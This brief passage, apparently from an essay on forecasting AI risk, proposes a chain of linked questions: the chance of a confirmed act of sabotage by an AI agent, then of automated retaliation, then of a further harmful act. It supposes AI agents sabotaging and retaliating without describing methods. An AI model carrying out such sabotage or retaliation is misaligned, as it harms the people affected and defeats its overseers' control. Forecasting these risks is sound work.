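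Forecasters would learn more from several linked questions than from one. They could estimate the chance of a confirmed act of sabotage by an agent, then the chance of automated retaliation if that happens, and then the chance of a third, more harmful act. If sabotage became common but retaliation didn't, that would show that the later conditions were limiting conflict.
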